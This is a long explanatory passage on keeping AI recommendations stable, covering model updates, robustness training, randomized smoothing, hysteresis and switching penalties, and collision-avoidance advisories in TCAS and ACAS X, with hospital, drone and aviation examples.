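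This does not contradict the results of the game. Marvin's update changed which labels were wrong, so players who kept their old habits lost money. Wang and Yin deliberately kept the recommendations the same in every group, so no group got less accurate advice than another. Earnings were the measure in the game, while Wang and Yin measured adoption and stated attitudes. A hospital that surveyed its nurses after an update could therefore find lower trust when the advice was as good as before, or unchanged trust when the AI was making errors in different cases.

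### Can operators tell why the advice changed?

Hatherley argues that updates create a distinct problem he calls update opacity, in which even an expert cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same inputs. He imagines a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and the model gives a different diagnosis for each. The same can happen on a single day if the doctor works at two hospitals that update their copies of the model separately.

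Newer versions are not always better, so the doctor cannot assume that the second diagnosis is right. Hatherley argues that the doctor may need to know how the model's reasoning changed to choose between the two diagnoses, and that the model is too complex for her to find out. She may defer to the new version because it is new, or because she is too tired to investigate. Explanation tools mostly describe only the current version. A tool could in principle explain the difference between two versions, but it would only approximate the real reasons and could make a wrong answer sound convincing.

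One objection is that this holds AI to a higher standard than people. Consultants change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor learning why. Hatherley replies that doctors can ask a consultant for reasons, that small changes affect a person's judgement less erratically than a model's, and that one model can influence millions of decisions. The first reply is weaker for guidelines, because a doctor cannot question a document either. But she can usually look up the evidence behind a guideline, which she cannot do for a changed weight in a neural network.

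Knowing which cases an update affects may also matter more than knowing why the advice changed. The players never learned why Marvin failed on blue squares, and they did not need to. A nurse who knows that the new version is unreliable for patients on opioids can check those patients without understanding the model. Reasons matter more when a patient fits no known pattern, and Hatherley's argument is more persuasive in those cases. He suggests that simple, interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. For example, if a score is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the normalised breathing rate, operators can see what an update changed.

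### Notices, examples and practice

A release note is the easiest way to prepare operators, but one that only announces an update may do harm. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people classify shapes or animals with a simulated AI that was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, some participants read that the developers had updated the model, while others read an apology, a promise, a denial or nothing. The AI was equally accurate for all participants, but those told of an update ended with more trust than they had at the start. The AI did perform better after the notice. If the same notice came before an update that changed which cases the AI got wrong, it could encourage nurses to check the AI less when they should check it more.

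Hatherley discusses a fuller note, called an update card, that would list changes in accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. He doubts that such general information would help with a particular patient, and if updates came every few days, nobody could keep the cards current. A card that specified which kinds of patients were affected ("more likely to miss deterioration in patients on opioids") would be more useful than one that gave only the new accuracy.

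To write that sentence, the developer has to find the pattern. The hospital can run both versions on last year's records and list the patients whose advice would have changed. With 10,000 patients and a churn of 3%, the list has 300 names, too many for a nurse to study but enough to show whether the new mistakes cluster in one group. Backward Compatibility ML, an open-source library, shows developers where two models' errors overlap and which categories contain the new ones (*Project Overview*). But Bansal and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to summarise the differences between two models in terms people can understand.

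Showing operators well-chosen examples can help them judge an update. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. Most of them then watched the old and updated agents side by side and chose which to keep. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw both agents on the board they had just corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who saw the board on which the two agents' scores differed most. Performance on the corrected board was a poor guide to performance on other boards. Nurses who tried a new version only on the kinds of patient they had complained about might misjudge it in the same way.

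In the game, the researchers could easily choose the board with the largest difference because they could calculate every score. A hospital would need past patients with known outcomes to find such an example. One dramatic example could also make a mostly beneficial update look bad. Showing several examples, including cases where the new version does better, and reporting how common each kind is would be safer.

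Practicing on such cases before the launch would also let operators do some of their relearning before they treat real patients. Bansal and colleagues object that training for frequent updates would take too much of experts' time and that one update can change too many things to teach. Both objections are weaker if a hospital updates once a year and teaches only the one or two largest groups of new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also see training and compatible updates as complementary, since a more compatible update leaves operators less to learn. Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) similarly recommends explaining the changes when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much.

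None of these experiments tested professionals on their own work. The game deliberately excluded expertise, so we can infer little from it about nurses who can recognise a deteriorating patient without the system's help. They might catch many of the new mistakes at the bedside. Wang and Yin cite earlier research in which people who knew enough about the subject adjusted their trust as a system's performance changed. But a nurse's habits form over months or years of use, and may be harder to give up than habits formed over 75 objects in a game. A hospital that installs a new version one ward at a time could test whether practice helps more than a notice, by comparing how many of the new version's mistakes nurses catch on wards that practised beforehand and on wards that received only a notice.

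## Can a model be trained to be less sensitive?

Developers can try to make a system's advice change less often by training a model whose score barely moves when a patient's reading is slightly off. Training can't remove the boundary between "call" and "wait", but it can increase each patient's safe distance from it. For a single threshold, that distance is *m*/*L*, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the scores changes *m* and *L* by the same factor, so training has to lower *L* without shrinking the margins in proportion.

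### Networks with a built-in limit

Calculating the exact *L* of a large, finished network is impractical because the problem is NP-hard (*LiST*, 2026). Multiplying the limits of the layers gives an upper bound, but it is usually so high that the safe distance is close to zero. Developers can instead build the network so that every layer has a limit of 1, which gives the whole network a limit of 1 and prevents it from enlarging a difference.

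One method divides a layer's weights by the most that the layer can multiply the difference between two inputs. If a layer can at most triple a difference, dividing its weights by three lowers its limit to 1. The software repeats this throughout training, so the network learns to work within the limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that a common way of measuring a layer's limit approaches the true value from below. Stopping the calculation early therefore underestimates the limit and makes the safe distance look longer than it is.

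The limit is of little use if the margins are tiny, so developers also change what training penalises. For a desired safe distance *ε*, measured in a straight line, one such penalty is

loss = max(0, √2 *Lε* − *M*),

where *M* is the correct action's lead over the best alternative. With *L* = 1 and *ε* = 0.1, the correct action has to lead by 0.141. A patient for whom it leads by 0.10 adds 0.041 to the loss, while one for whom it leads by 0.20 adds nothing.

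*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applied this approach to networks with up to two billion parameters and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A photograph counted as certified if the network classified it correctly and no change within a stated distance could alter the answer. A network trained for a distance of 36/255, enough to change one pixel value by 36 steps out of 255, classified 57.0% of photographs correctly, and 41.2% were certified. Training a network of the same size for a distance of 1, about seven times as far, reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points, to 41.0%, and the share of certified photographs to 22.4%.

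Once trained, such a network can give its answer and its safe distance in a single run. But the guarantee covers only stability, so a network that is wrong about a patient stays wrong throughout the safe distance. The method does not work as it stands for most language models, because attention, the mechanism that relates the words of a text to each other, has no finite *L*. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention, but *Lipschitz Thinking* reports no known substitute with guarantees comparable to those for image networks.

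### Training on disturbed inputs

Developers can also leave the network's structure alone and change its training examples. They copy each patient's record, add realistic errors to the readings, and train the model to give the same correct answer for the copy. Adversarial training does this with the most harmful error instead of a typical one. It chooses the weights *θ* that minimise the average of

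max loss(*f*_*θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), over all disturbances *δ* no larger than *ε*,

where *x* is the record and *y* the right answer. For each record, the software first searches for the disturbance that makes the model most wrong, then adjusts the weights to do better on the disturbed record.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because its search for the worst disturbance can miss it. Developers can only test the finished model against the attacks they know, and many defences that looked strong later failed against better attacks. The method can also take a great deal of computation. The best result that *Lipschitz Thinking* cites for the small CIFAR-10 images is 74% accuracy under attack, which took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers who achieved it estimated that reaching the method's ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations,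 roughly a billion times as many.

Hospitals that face only ordinary measurement errors do not need to search for the worst possible error during training. Their developers can train the model on copies of patient records with added errors of the kinds and sizes in the fault log, which should take little more computation than ordinary training. They must still choose the errors carefully, because the method assumes that the right action is the same for the original record and the copy. If they lower blood pressures by 30 millimetres of mercury in the copies and keep the label "wait", they train the model to recommend waiting when patients are really deteriorating.

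### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can be added to any existing model, although it works better if the model was trained on noisy inputs. The software makes many copies of the patient's readings and adds noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. It then runs the model on every copy and recommends the action the model chose most often.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the original readings can move without changing the winner. For a choice between two actions, the certified radius is

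*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where *p* is the winning action's share of the votes over all possible noisy copies. Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, converts that share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28.

| Share of votes for the winner | Radius at *σ* = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.006 |
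| 60% | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.58 |

The noisy copies form a cloud around the patient's readings. Suppose the model's boundary is a straight line and 90% of the cloud lies on the "call" side. The centre of the cloud is then 1.28*σ* from the line. If the readings move towards the line, the cloud moves with them, and "call" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the line. Cohen and colleagues proved that a straight boundary is the worst case, so the radius holds for a boundary of any shape. The formula is also a version of *m*/*L*. If the score is Φ⁻¹(*p*), the margin *m* equals the score and the Lipschitz constant *L* is at most 1/*σ*.

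Smoothing guarantees almost nothing for close cases, because a nearly even vote means that the patient may be right beside the boundary. It can shift or straighten the boundary but not remove it. A better proof would not help, since Cohen and colleagues showed that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

In practice the radius is even smaller, because the software can test only a limited number of copies. If 60 out of 100 copies produce "call", the true share could plausibly be as low as 51.3% (the one-sided 95% limit), so the guaranteed radius is only 0.008. If 600 out of 1,000 do, the guaranteed radius is about 0.05, but the test takes ten times the computation. The random sampling can itself cause flips. When the true share for "call" is 51%, a new sample of 100 copies will produce a majority for waiting nearly 40% of the time.

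On ImageNet, noise of 0.25 gave 67% accuracy, with 49% of photographs certified to a distance of 0.5. Noise of 0.50 reduced accuracy to 57%, with 37% certified to a distance of 1. Seven years later, Hu and colleagues certified far fewer at the same distance, 22.4%. However, the guarantee from smoothing holds only with high probability, and each answer requires many runs of the model.

The noise levels in these experiments are too large for a patient's vital signs. If systolic pressure ranges from 50 to 250, noise of 0.25 on the normalised scale is 50 millimetres of mercury. A photograph remains recognisable under heavy noise because its many pixels carry overlapping information, but a patient has only one blood pressure reading. With more realistic noise of 3 millimetres, if 90% of the noisy copies produce the same recommendation, the majority recommendation is guaranteed to hold for errors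 of up to 3.8 millimetres. With 60% agreement, the guarantee covers only 0.8 millimetres. A hospital could therefore protect clear cases against ordinary cuff errors, but not the borderline cases where most flips occur.

### Penalties for jumpy controls

Some systems recommend an amount, such as the rate of a drug infusion or the output of a generator. Policies learned by reinforcement learning often swing between extremes on such tasks. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a controller that had to bring a number to a target. The best action was to move by the remaining distance, but the learned policy made nearly all-or-nothing moves and oscillated around the target.

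Their remedy subtracts two penalties from the policy's training objective *J*:

*J* − *λ*_T ‖*π*(*s*_t) − *π*(*s*_{t+1})‖ − *λ*_S ‖*π*(*s*_t) − *π*(*s̃*_t)‖.

Here *π*(*s*_t) is the action in the current state, *s*_{t+1} is the next state, and *s̃*_t is a copy of the current state with random noise. The first penalty discourages different actions in successive states, and the second does the same for neighbouring states. Suppose a policy sets an infusion at 4.0 millilitres an hour now, 4.6 at the next reading and 4.2 for the noisy copy. If both weights are 0.5, the total penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. With these penalties, the policy in the simple task came much closer to the ideal one.

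The researchers then trained controllers for a drone, which had to turn at the speed its pilot requested. The table gives results from real flights. The three rows with penalties are averages over ten trained controllers, while the earlier learned controller is the best one from a previous project.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier learned controller | 5.19 | 22.87 |
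| Successive states penalised | 7.82 | 7.59 |
| Neighbouring states penalised | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| Both penalised | 9.28 | 4.86 |
| Classical controller, no learning | 5.01 | 8.07 |

Using both penalties reduced the current by 79% compared with the earlier learned controller but raised the tracking error by 79%. Mysore and colleagues considered the error acceptable for flight. All ten controllers with both penalties were safe to fly, whereas most of the previous project's controllers were not.

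A recent successor, *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses only the penalty on successive states and increases it gradually during training. The paper shows that this penalty also limits some differences between neighbouring states. Suppose two neighbouring states with doses of 4 and 6 can both lead to a third state with a dose of 5. Pulling each dose towards 5 also brings the two doses closer together. This effect can be weak where neighbouring states do not lead to similar states.

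On five simulated control tasks with two learning algorithms, the method reduced a measure of rapid oscillation by 63.2% on average without lowering the average reward in any of the ten tests. It lengthened training by 19.8%, less than any of the five competing methods did. The comparison probably favours the new method somewhat, because the researchers tuned it and one competitor themselves but took the settings for the other four from an earlier paper.

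Increasing the penalty gradually made a difference in some tasks. With one algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot, applying the full penalty from the start reduced the reward by 30% compared with no penalty, while increasing the penalty gradually raised the reward. Ahn and colleagues suggest that a policy finds good actions more easily if it can explore them before it has to smooth them.

These penalties suit continuous controls because a policy that would jump from 4.0 to 4.6 millilitres can move to 4.3 instead. A choice between "call" and "wait" has no intermediate option. A developer could penalise changes in the probability of "call", but a move from 0.51 to 0.49 would still reverse the recommendation, and the penalty may pull clear cases closer to the threshold. Bounded networks, training on disturbed inputs and randomized smoothing are more suitable for discrete actions because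 they are meant to move cases away from the boundary.

### Widening the gap between discrete actions

Learned policies that choose among discrete actions have a further problem when they decide often, because the *Q* values of the best and second-best actions are then nearly equal. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) adapt an idea of Baird's to widen that gap during training. Ordinary Q-learning repeatedly moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards a target, the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The modified rule uses

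new target = usual target − *α* [*V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *V*(*s*) is the highest *Q* value in that state and *α* is at least 0 but less than 1. For the best action the bracket is zero, so its target stays the same. Every other action loses a share of its current shortfall at each round. Repeating this eventually multiplies the gap by 1/(1 − *α*), so with *α* = 0.9 a gap of 0.01 grows to 0.10.

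In the earlier example of treatment decisions every five minutes, estimation errors of up to 0.04 could reverse a gap of 0.01. The rule widens that gap to 0.10, which errors of that size could not reverse, but it also enlarges the errors. An error that recurs in every round grows tenfold, as the gap does. Independent errors partly cancel between rounds and typically grow only about 2.3 times, so the rule helps mainly against these. If the *Q* values are already accurate, the rule does not help with a noisy cuff, because the boundary between the two treatments stays where it was.

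Bellemare and colleagues tested the rule on 60 Atari video games by changing one line of a standard learning program. Scores were significantly better on 37 games and worse on one, with a median improvement of 8.4%. A variant that also favours repeating the previous action had a median improvement of 9.1%. The rule adds almost no computation. However, the proof that it preserves the best action assumes exact *Q* values, which a neural network does not have. Bellemare and colleagues measured the gaps in one episode of a game and found them much larger, but they did not report how often the programs switched actions.

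### What if the small change matters?

Reducing a model's response to noise can also reduce its response to small changes that matter. Suppose a patient's score is 0.35, the threshold for recommending a call is 0.50, and the score can change by at most *L* = 2 times the straight-line distance between inputs. If systolic pressure falls by 10 millimetres of mercury, or 0.05 on the normalised scale, the score can rise by at most 0.10, to 0.45. The system then cannot recommend a call, even if the fall makes one necessary. If two other readings also worsen by 0.05 each, the total distance is about 0.087 and the score can reach 0.52. The limit therefore does the most harm when a small change in one reading is the only warning.

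The drone flights showed a similar loss. A controller should change the motor speeds when the pilot gives a new command, but the smoothed controllers followed commands less accurately. *L2C2* (2022), which proposes a different smoothing penalty, also warns that too much smoothing can prevent a policy from learning the best actions.

Developers can reduce the loss by limiting sensitivity selectively. For example, they can measure each input in units of its usual error before setting the limit. A blood pressure change of 3 millimetres and a much smaller relative change in a precise laboratory result might then both count as one unit, so the model can respond more strongly to the precise result. *L2C2* lets the limit vary by situation, so a policy can respond sharply in some and smoothly in others. Neither adjustment helps when the noise and the warning sign look the same in the data.

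A flip rate cannot reveal this loss, and neither can certified accuracy, which assumes the right answer stays the same throughout the safe distance. A hospital also needs pairs of cases in which the right action differs. Clinicians can create these by making the smallest edit to a record that would change their own decision, such as adding new confusion or lowering the blood pressure. Other clinicians should judge the two versions without knowing what the edit was meant to do. The hospital can then run the original model and the less sensitive one on these pairs and count the pairs in which each correctly changes its recommendation.

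Suppose a test has 900 pairs that should get the same advice and 100 that should not.

| | Original model | Less sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted flips | 72 | 27 |
| Warranted changes missed | 5 | 15 |
| Total, if a missed change counts nine times as much | 117 | 162 |

The less sensitive model has far fewer flips but a worse total. If a missed change counted only three times as much as a flip, the less sensitive model would have the better total, 72 against 87. The hospital should also adjust the totals if warranted changes are rarer on its wards than in the test.

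Such a test should include changes of several sizes, because a model that responds to every large deterioration may still miss small ones. For a policy trained with a penalty on successive states, the test should also include sequences of readings and measure the delay before the advice changes. Repeating the test at several smoothing strengths would show how much the hospital can reduce flips before the model starts to miss warranted changes.

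### When a simpler model is the better choice

A simpler model that is equally accurate may make most of these methods unnecessary. In a logistic regression that uses the readings directly, the distance to the decision boundary is easy to calculate exactly. The model computes a weighted sum of the readings before converting it to a probability. The safe distance is the gap between that sum and the threshold, divided by the length of the weight vector. With weights of 3 and 4, that length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a patient whose sum is 0.5 above the threshold has a safe distance of 0.1. The standard solver also avoids the random differences between training runs that Miller and Blume found in neural networks.

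Cohen and colleagues prove that randomized smoothing leaves the recommendations of a two-way linear model unchanged, because noise is equally likely to push the score up or down. A logistic regression whose recommendation flips when its score moves between 0.49 and 0.51 would still flip after smoothing.

A simple model can still be sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The output of a regression with large weights can change sharply, and the output of a short decision tree or a points system such as NEWS2 jumps when a reading crosses a cutoff. A simple model can also miss combinations of readings that matter only together, even if it is as accurate on average as a more complex one. Before choosing a simple model, a hospital should compare the models on patients near the threshold and on the pairs of cases where the recommendation should change.

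The drone results show why a comparison should include a simple method. The classical controller, a short formula with a few tuned constants, tracked the pilot's commands more accurately than any learned controller in the table and used about a third as much current as the earlier learned controller. The controllers with both penalties used even less current, so they would be preferable only if saving power mattered more than following the pilot closely.

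## How can recommendations be kept from switching back and forth?

Developers can also change the rule that turns the model's scores into advice, without changing the model itself. Such rules require few resources, work with any model that produces a score, and can be tested on last year's records before nurses see the advice. Their main drawback is that the advice is slower to change when a patient really does get worse.

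To compare them, suppose the patient from the opening example has a true score of 0.48, meaning the score she would get from perfect measurements. Each reading differs from it by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The system takes 12 readings an hour and recommends a call at 0.50 or above, so the right advice is to wait. Noise lifts 25% of readings to that threshold or higher. Successive readings therefore lead to different advice about 38% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), and the advice switches about 4.5 times an hour.

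### Two thresholds instead of one

Hysteresis means using a higher threshold to start recommending an action than to stop recommending it. Suppose the system starts recommending a call when a reading reaches 0.53 and stops when a reading falls below 0.47. Between those values it keeps its current recommendation, as a thermostat leaves the heating on or off until the room is clearly too warm or too cold.

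The number of switches follows from a calculation with two states, "wait" and "call". While the advice is "wait", only a reading of 0.53 or more changes it, and the chance of that is *a* = 0.048. While the advice is "call", only a reading below 0.47 changes it, and the chance of that is *b* = 0.369. Let *π* be the share of readings at which the advice is "call". Over a long period the advice must start and stop equally often, so

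(1 − *π*)*a* = *πb*, which gives *π* = *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 0.115.

The chance of a switch at any reading is 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*) = 0.085, or about 1.0 switch an hour.

Suppose the true score rises to 0.52 just after a reading, while the advice is "wait". With the plain threshold, each new reading has a 75% chance of triggering the call, so the mean delay is 1/0.75 readings, or 6.7 minutes. With hysteresis, the chance is 37% and the mean delay is 13.5 minutes.

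With hysteresis, the call takes an extra seven minutes but is stronger evidence that the true score is above 0.50. A reading of 0.50 or more is three times as likely at a true score of 0.52 as at 0.48, whereas a reading of 0.53 or more is nearly eight times as likely. The recommendation is also steadier. While the true score stays at 0.52, the system with hysteresis recommends the call 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the plain threshold.

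The designer can choose which error to risk. Starting to recommend a call when the score reaches 0.50 and stopping when it falls below 0.44 removes the extra delay and still cuts the switches to 1.6 an hour. But the system would then recommend a call 73% of the time for the patient whose true score is 0.48. That may be acceptable where a needless call does little harm.

Hysteresis also makes the advice depend on past scores. Two patients can both score 0.50 while the first patient's screen shows "call" and the second's shows "wait", because the first score fell to 0.50 and the second rose to it. A nurse who compares the two screens could reasonably think the system is broken.

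### Averaging recent scores

Averaging over time replaces the latest score with a weighted mean of recent ones. A common version updates a running average:

new average = 0.25 × newest reading + 0.75 × old average.

This average has a standard deviation of about 0.011, which is √(0.25 / 1.75), or 0.38, times the 0.03 of a single reading. The threshold is now 1.8 standard deviations above the true score instead of 0.7, so the share of values above it falls from 25% to 4%. Successive averages also share most of their readings, so they tend to stay on the same side of the threshold, and the advice switches only about 0.5 times an hour.

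The weights on the readings, from newest to oldest, are 0.25, 0.19, 0.14 and so on, so the readings' weighted average age is three readings. If the true score climbs steadily by 0.01 at each reading, the average stays 0.03 below it, a lag of 15 minutes. When the true score jumps from 0.48 to 0.52, the call comes about 16 minutes later on average. A bigger change can trigger the call much sooner. If the average is at 0.48, a single reading of 0.56 raises it to 0.50 and triggers the call at once.

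All this assumes that errors are independent. If a loose cuff raises every score for an hour, the average becomes too high and stays too high for a while after the nurse refits the cuff.

### Minimum holding times

A minimum holding time keeps each new recommendation in place for a set period, even if the scores change. If the period is 30 minutes and the threshold is still 0.50, a "wait" lasts about 45 minutes on average and a "call" about 32, so the advice switches 1.6 times an hour.

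The table compares the rules. The delays assume that the advice is "wait" when the true score rises to 0.52.

| Rule | Switches per hour at 0.48 | Share of the time it wrongly recommends a call | Mean delay after a rise to 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold | 4.5 | 25% | 6.7 minutes |
| Hysteresis, 0.53 and 0.47 | 1.0 | 11% | 13.5 minutes |
| Averaging, weight 0.25 | 0.5 | 4% | About 16 minutes |
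| Holding for 30 minutes | 1.6 | 41% | 6.7 to 31.7 minutes |

Holding times do badly here because they keep bad advice in place as well as good. A single noisy reading can trigger a wrong recommendation, which the rule then keeps on the screen for half an hour. The delay is 6.7 minutes if the last holding period has already ended and 31.7 minutes if it has just begun.

Holding times make more sense where half-finished actions do harm. For instance, a holding time that covers both of the grid dispatcher's switching operations keeps the plan from changing halfway. Averaging works well when readings are frequent, their noise is independent, and the condition changes slowly. Hysteresis works well for patients whose scores stay near the threshold, and the system has to store only its current advice. A system can also combine these rules, for example by averaging the scores and then applying two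 thresholds to the average, but the delays add up.

### Putting a price on a switch

When there are more than two actions, or the actions differ in value, it is easier to set a switching penalty, *c*, and keep the current action unless another beats it by more than *c*.

For two actions this is hysteresis in another form. Let *p* be the patient's risk, *M* the harm of a missed emergency and *N* the harm of a needless call. Waiting has an expected harm of *pM* and calling has one of (1 − *p*)*N*, so the advantage of calling is

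*D* = *pM* − (1 − *p*)*N*.

The system switches to "call" when *D* is above *c* and back to "wait" when it is below −*c*. If both harms are 1, *D* is 2*p* − 1, and a switching penalty *c* of 0.06 gives the thresholds used above, 0.53 and 0.47. If a missed emergency does nine times as much harm, *D* is 10*p* − 1, and the same penalty gives thresholds of 0.106 and 0.094, which are a fifth as far apart. Keeping a fixed band of 0.03 on either side of the threshold would hold back some calls for the sake of stability, even though missing an emergency would do much more harm.

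To set *c*, suppose a switch does a one-off harm *K* and the new action is better by *g* at each of the next *n* readings. Switching gains *ng* and loses *K*, so it is worthwhile only if *g* is greater than *K*/*n*, which is therefore the value of *c*. In the earlier example of two treatments, the better one gained 0.01 every five minutes and a change of treatment lost 0.05, so changing is worthwhile only if the advantage will last for more than five readings, or 25 minutes. It is hard to estimate *n*, but if the ranking usually reverses within 15 minutes, the system should keep its current recommendation.

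A planner that optimises over time can work this out for itself, but only if the current recommendation is part of its state, the description of the situation from which it chooses. Write *s* for the patient's readings, *b* for the current recommendation, *a* for the next one and *r* for the immediate reward. The best achievable value is then

*V*(*s*, *b*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) − *K* (if *a* ≠ *b*) + expected *V*(*s*′, *a*) ],

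where *s*′ stands for the next readings. At a score of 0.51 the best advice may be "call" if a call is already on the screen and "wait" if it is not. A policy that sees only *s* has to give the same answer in both cases, so the best it can do is a single threshold, with all the switching that brings. The smoothness penalties described earlier don't solve this, because they don't tell the policy which action is under way.

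Ideally, *b* is what the operator is doing, which may differ from what the system last recommended. If the nurse ignored the call, withdrawing it disrupts nothing, and a switching penalty would discourage changing a plan that nobody is carrying out.

### Two aircraft, both descending

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how soon each will pass closest. At cruising height, it issues an advisory such as "climb" or "descend" when a dangerous pass is about 35 seconds away, which the pilots then follow. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". In a reversal, a crew's advisory changes from "climb" to "descend" or the other way round. Pilots find reversals surprising and may hesitate to follow them, so the designers allowed them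 only in limited circumstances.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident report, reconstructs the last minute before they collided. At 21:34:49 the air traffic controller began instructing the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as its crew began to descend, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

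TCAS then strengthened its advice to both aircraft without reversing it. It issued "increase descent" to the Boeing at 21:35:10 and "increase climb" to the Tupolev at 21:35:24. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, and all 71 people on board died.

According to BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. The underlying causes were incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS, and a night shift with only one controller working. But in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) argue that TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had detected that one aircraft was not complying and reversed the other's advisory to a climb.

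The installed version, 7.0, allowed reversals between two equipped aircraft. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, explains that version 7.0 failed to make them when the aircraft were converging in altitude and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. The advice stayed the same for 36 seconds when a change was warranted, yet it would have scored well on any count of flips. In the five years after the collision, observers found eight more such cases in European airspace.

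MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009) describes the version that corrected this. The change to the reversal rules was proposed in 2004, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory traces the proposal to the European observations. When Version 7.1 detects that the aircraft are still converging, it reverses the complying crew's advisory and gives the other crew one that fits what they are already doing, such as "maintain vertical speed". It waits at least 10 seconds after the first advisory, so that the crew has time to respond to it. It also reverses only if at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach, because a later reversal would be of little use. At Überlingen, those limits would have left 22 seconds for a reversal.

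The 10-second limit is a minimum time for holding a recommendation, and it is well founded because it matches the time a pilot needs to act. Under the rest of the rule, holding should end when the other aircraft's movement proves that the first plan has failed.

### Pricing reversals in ACAS X

Version 7.1 of TCAS changed little, yet it took nearly six years to develop and validate, and Europe required it on all large civil aircraft only from December 2015. The pace was slow partly because of how engineers had built TCAS. Kochenderfer (2010) describes rules written by hand over many years, including some whose justification nobody could trace any longer.

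Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of best actions. The designers assign a large penalty to a near-collision and smaller ones to issuing an advisory, reversing it, or strengthening it to a faster climb or descent. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each possible situation one second earlier, it calculates the expected penalty of every advisory, keeps the advisory with the lowest, and moves back another second. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, although the problem may need as many as 10 million states. In flight, the system estimates the situation once a second and looks up the best action in the table.

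As an invented example, suppose a near-collision has a penalty of 1 and the current advisory is "descend". Keeping that advisory leaves a 10% chance of a near-collision, while reversing it leaves 4%. If the penalty for reversing is 0.05, the expected total penalty is 0.09 for reversing and 0.10 for keeping, so the table reverses the advisory. If the penalty for reversing is 0.08, the total for reversing rises to 0.12, and the table keeps the more dangerous advisory. A higher reversal penalty can therefore reduce safety when the current advisory has become the riskier option.

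Penalising reversals also changes the table's earlier recommendations, because the penalty counts against issuing any advisory that may need reversing. When two aircraft are level at nearly the same height, the optimised table delays its first advisory briefly, until it is clearer which one will end up higher. TCAS has no such delay. A planner can avoid issuing a recommendation that it would probably have to withdraw, which a plain switching rule cannot do because it only holds on to recommendations already issued.

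The engineers did not set the penalty for reversals correctly at first. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of tuning in which they compared nine versions of the table with TCAS on recorded and simulated encounters. The first version was safer than TCAS but produced nearly five times as many reversals. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for reversals and made it infinite for every reversal after the first.

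| Measure | Last version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of near-collision | 59% lower |
| Disruptive advisories to climb or descend | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% to 68% fewer |
| Strengthened advisories | 6% more |

ACAS X strengthens advisories more often than TCAS by design. It starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary. TCAS often starts with a strong advisory and weakens it later, which it did more than 9,200 times in the tests. ACAS X weakened a climb or descent to a level-off only 14 times. The total number of changes to the advice can therefore fall even when one kind of change becomes more common.

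The engineers accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and made that advisory unsafe. Otherwise, they concluded that the system should have chosen a better advisory first. This test is close to the definition of a warranted change, and any hospital could apply the same reasoning to the reversals in its own log.

These results come from the system's developers and from simulation, and they have two other weaknesses. The recorded encounters were ones in which TCAS had issued an alert, so they leave out any in which only ACAS X would have done so, which biases the counts of alerts and reversals in its favor. The infinite cost also rules out a second reversal, even though one might be the right advice if the other pilot changes direction twice. The risk figures suggest that such cases are rare in the simulated encounters, but they could still be harmful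 when they occur.

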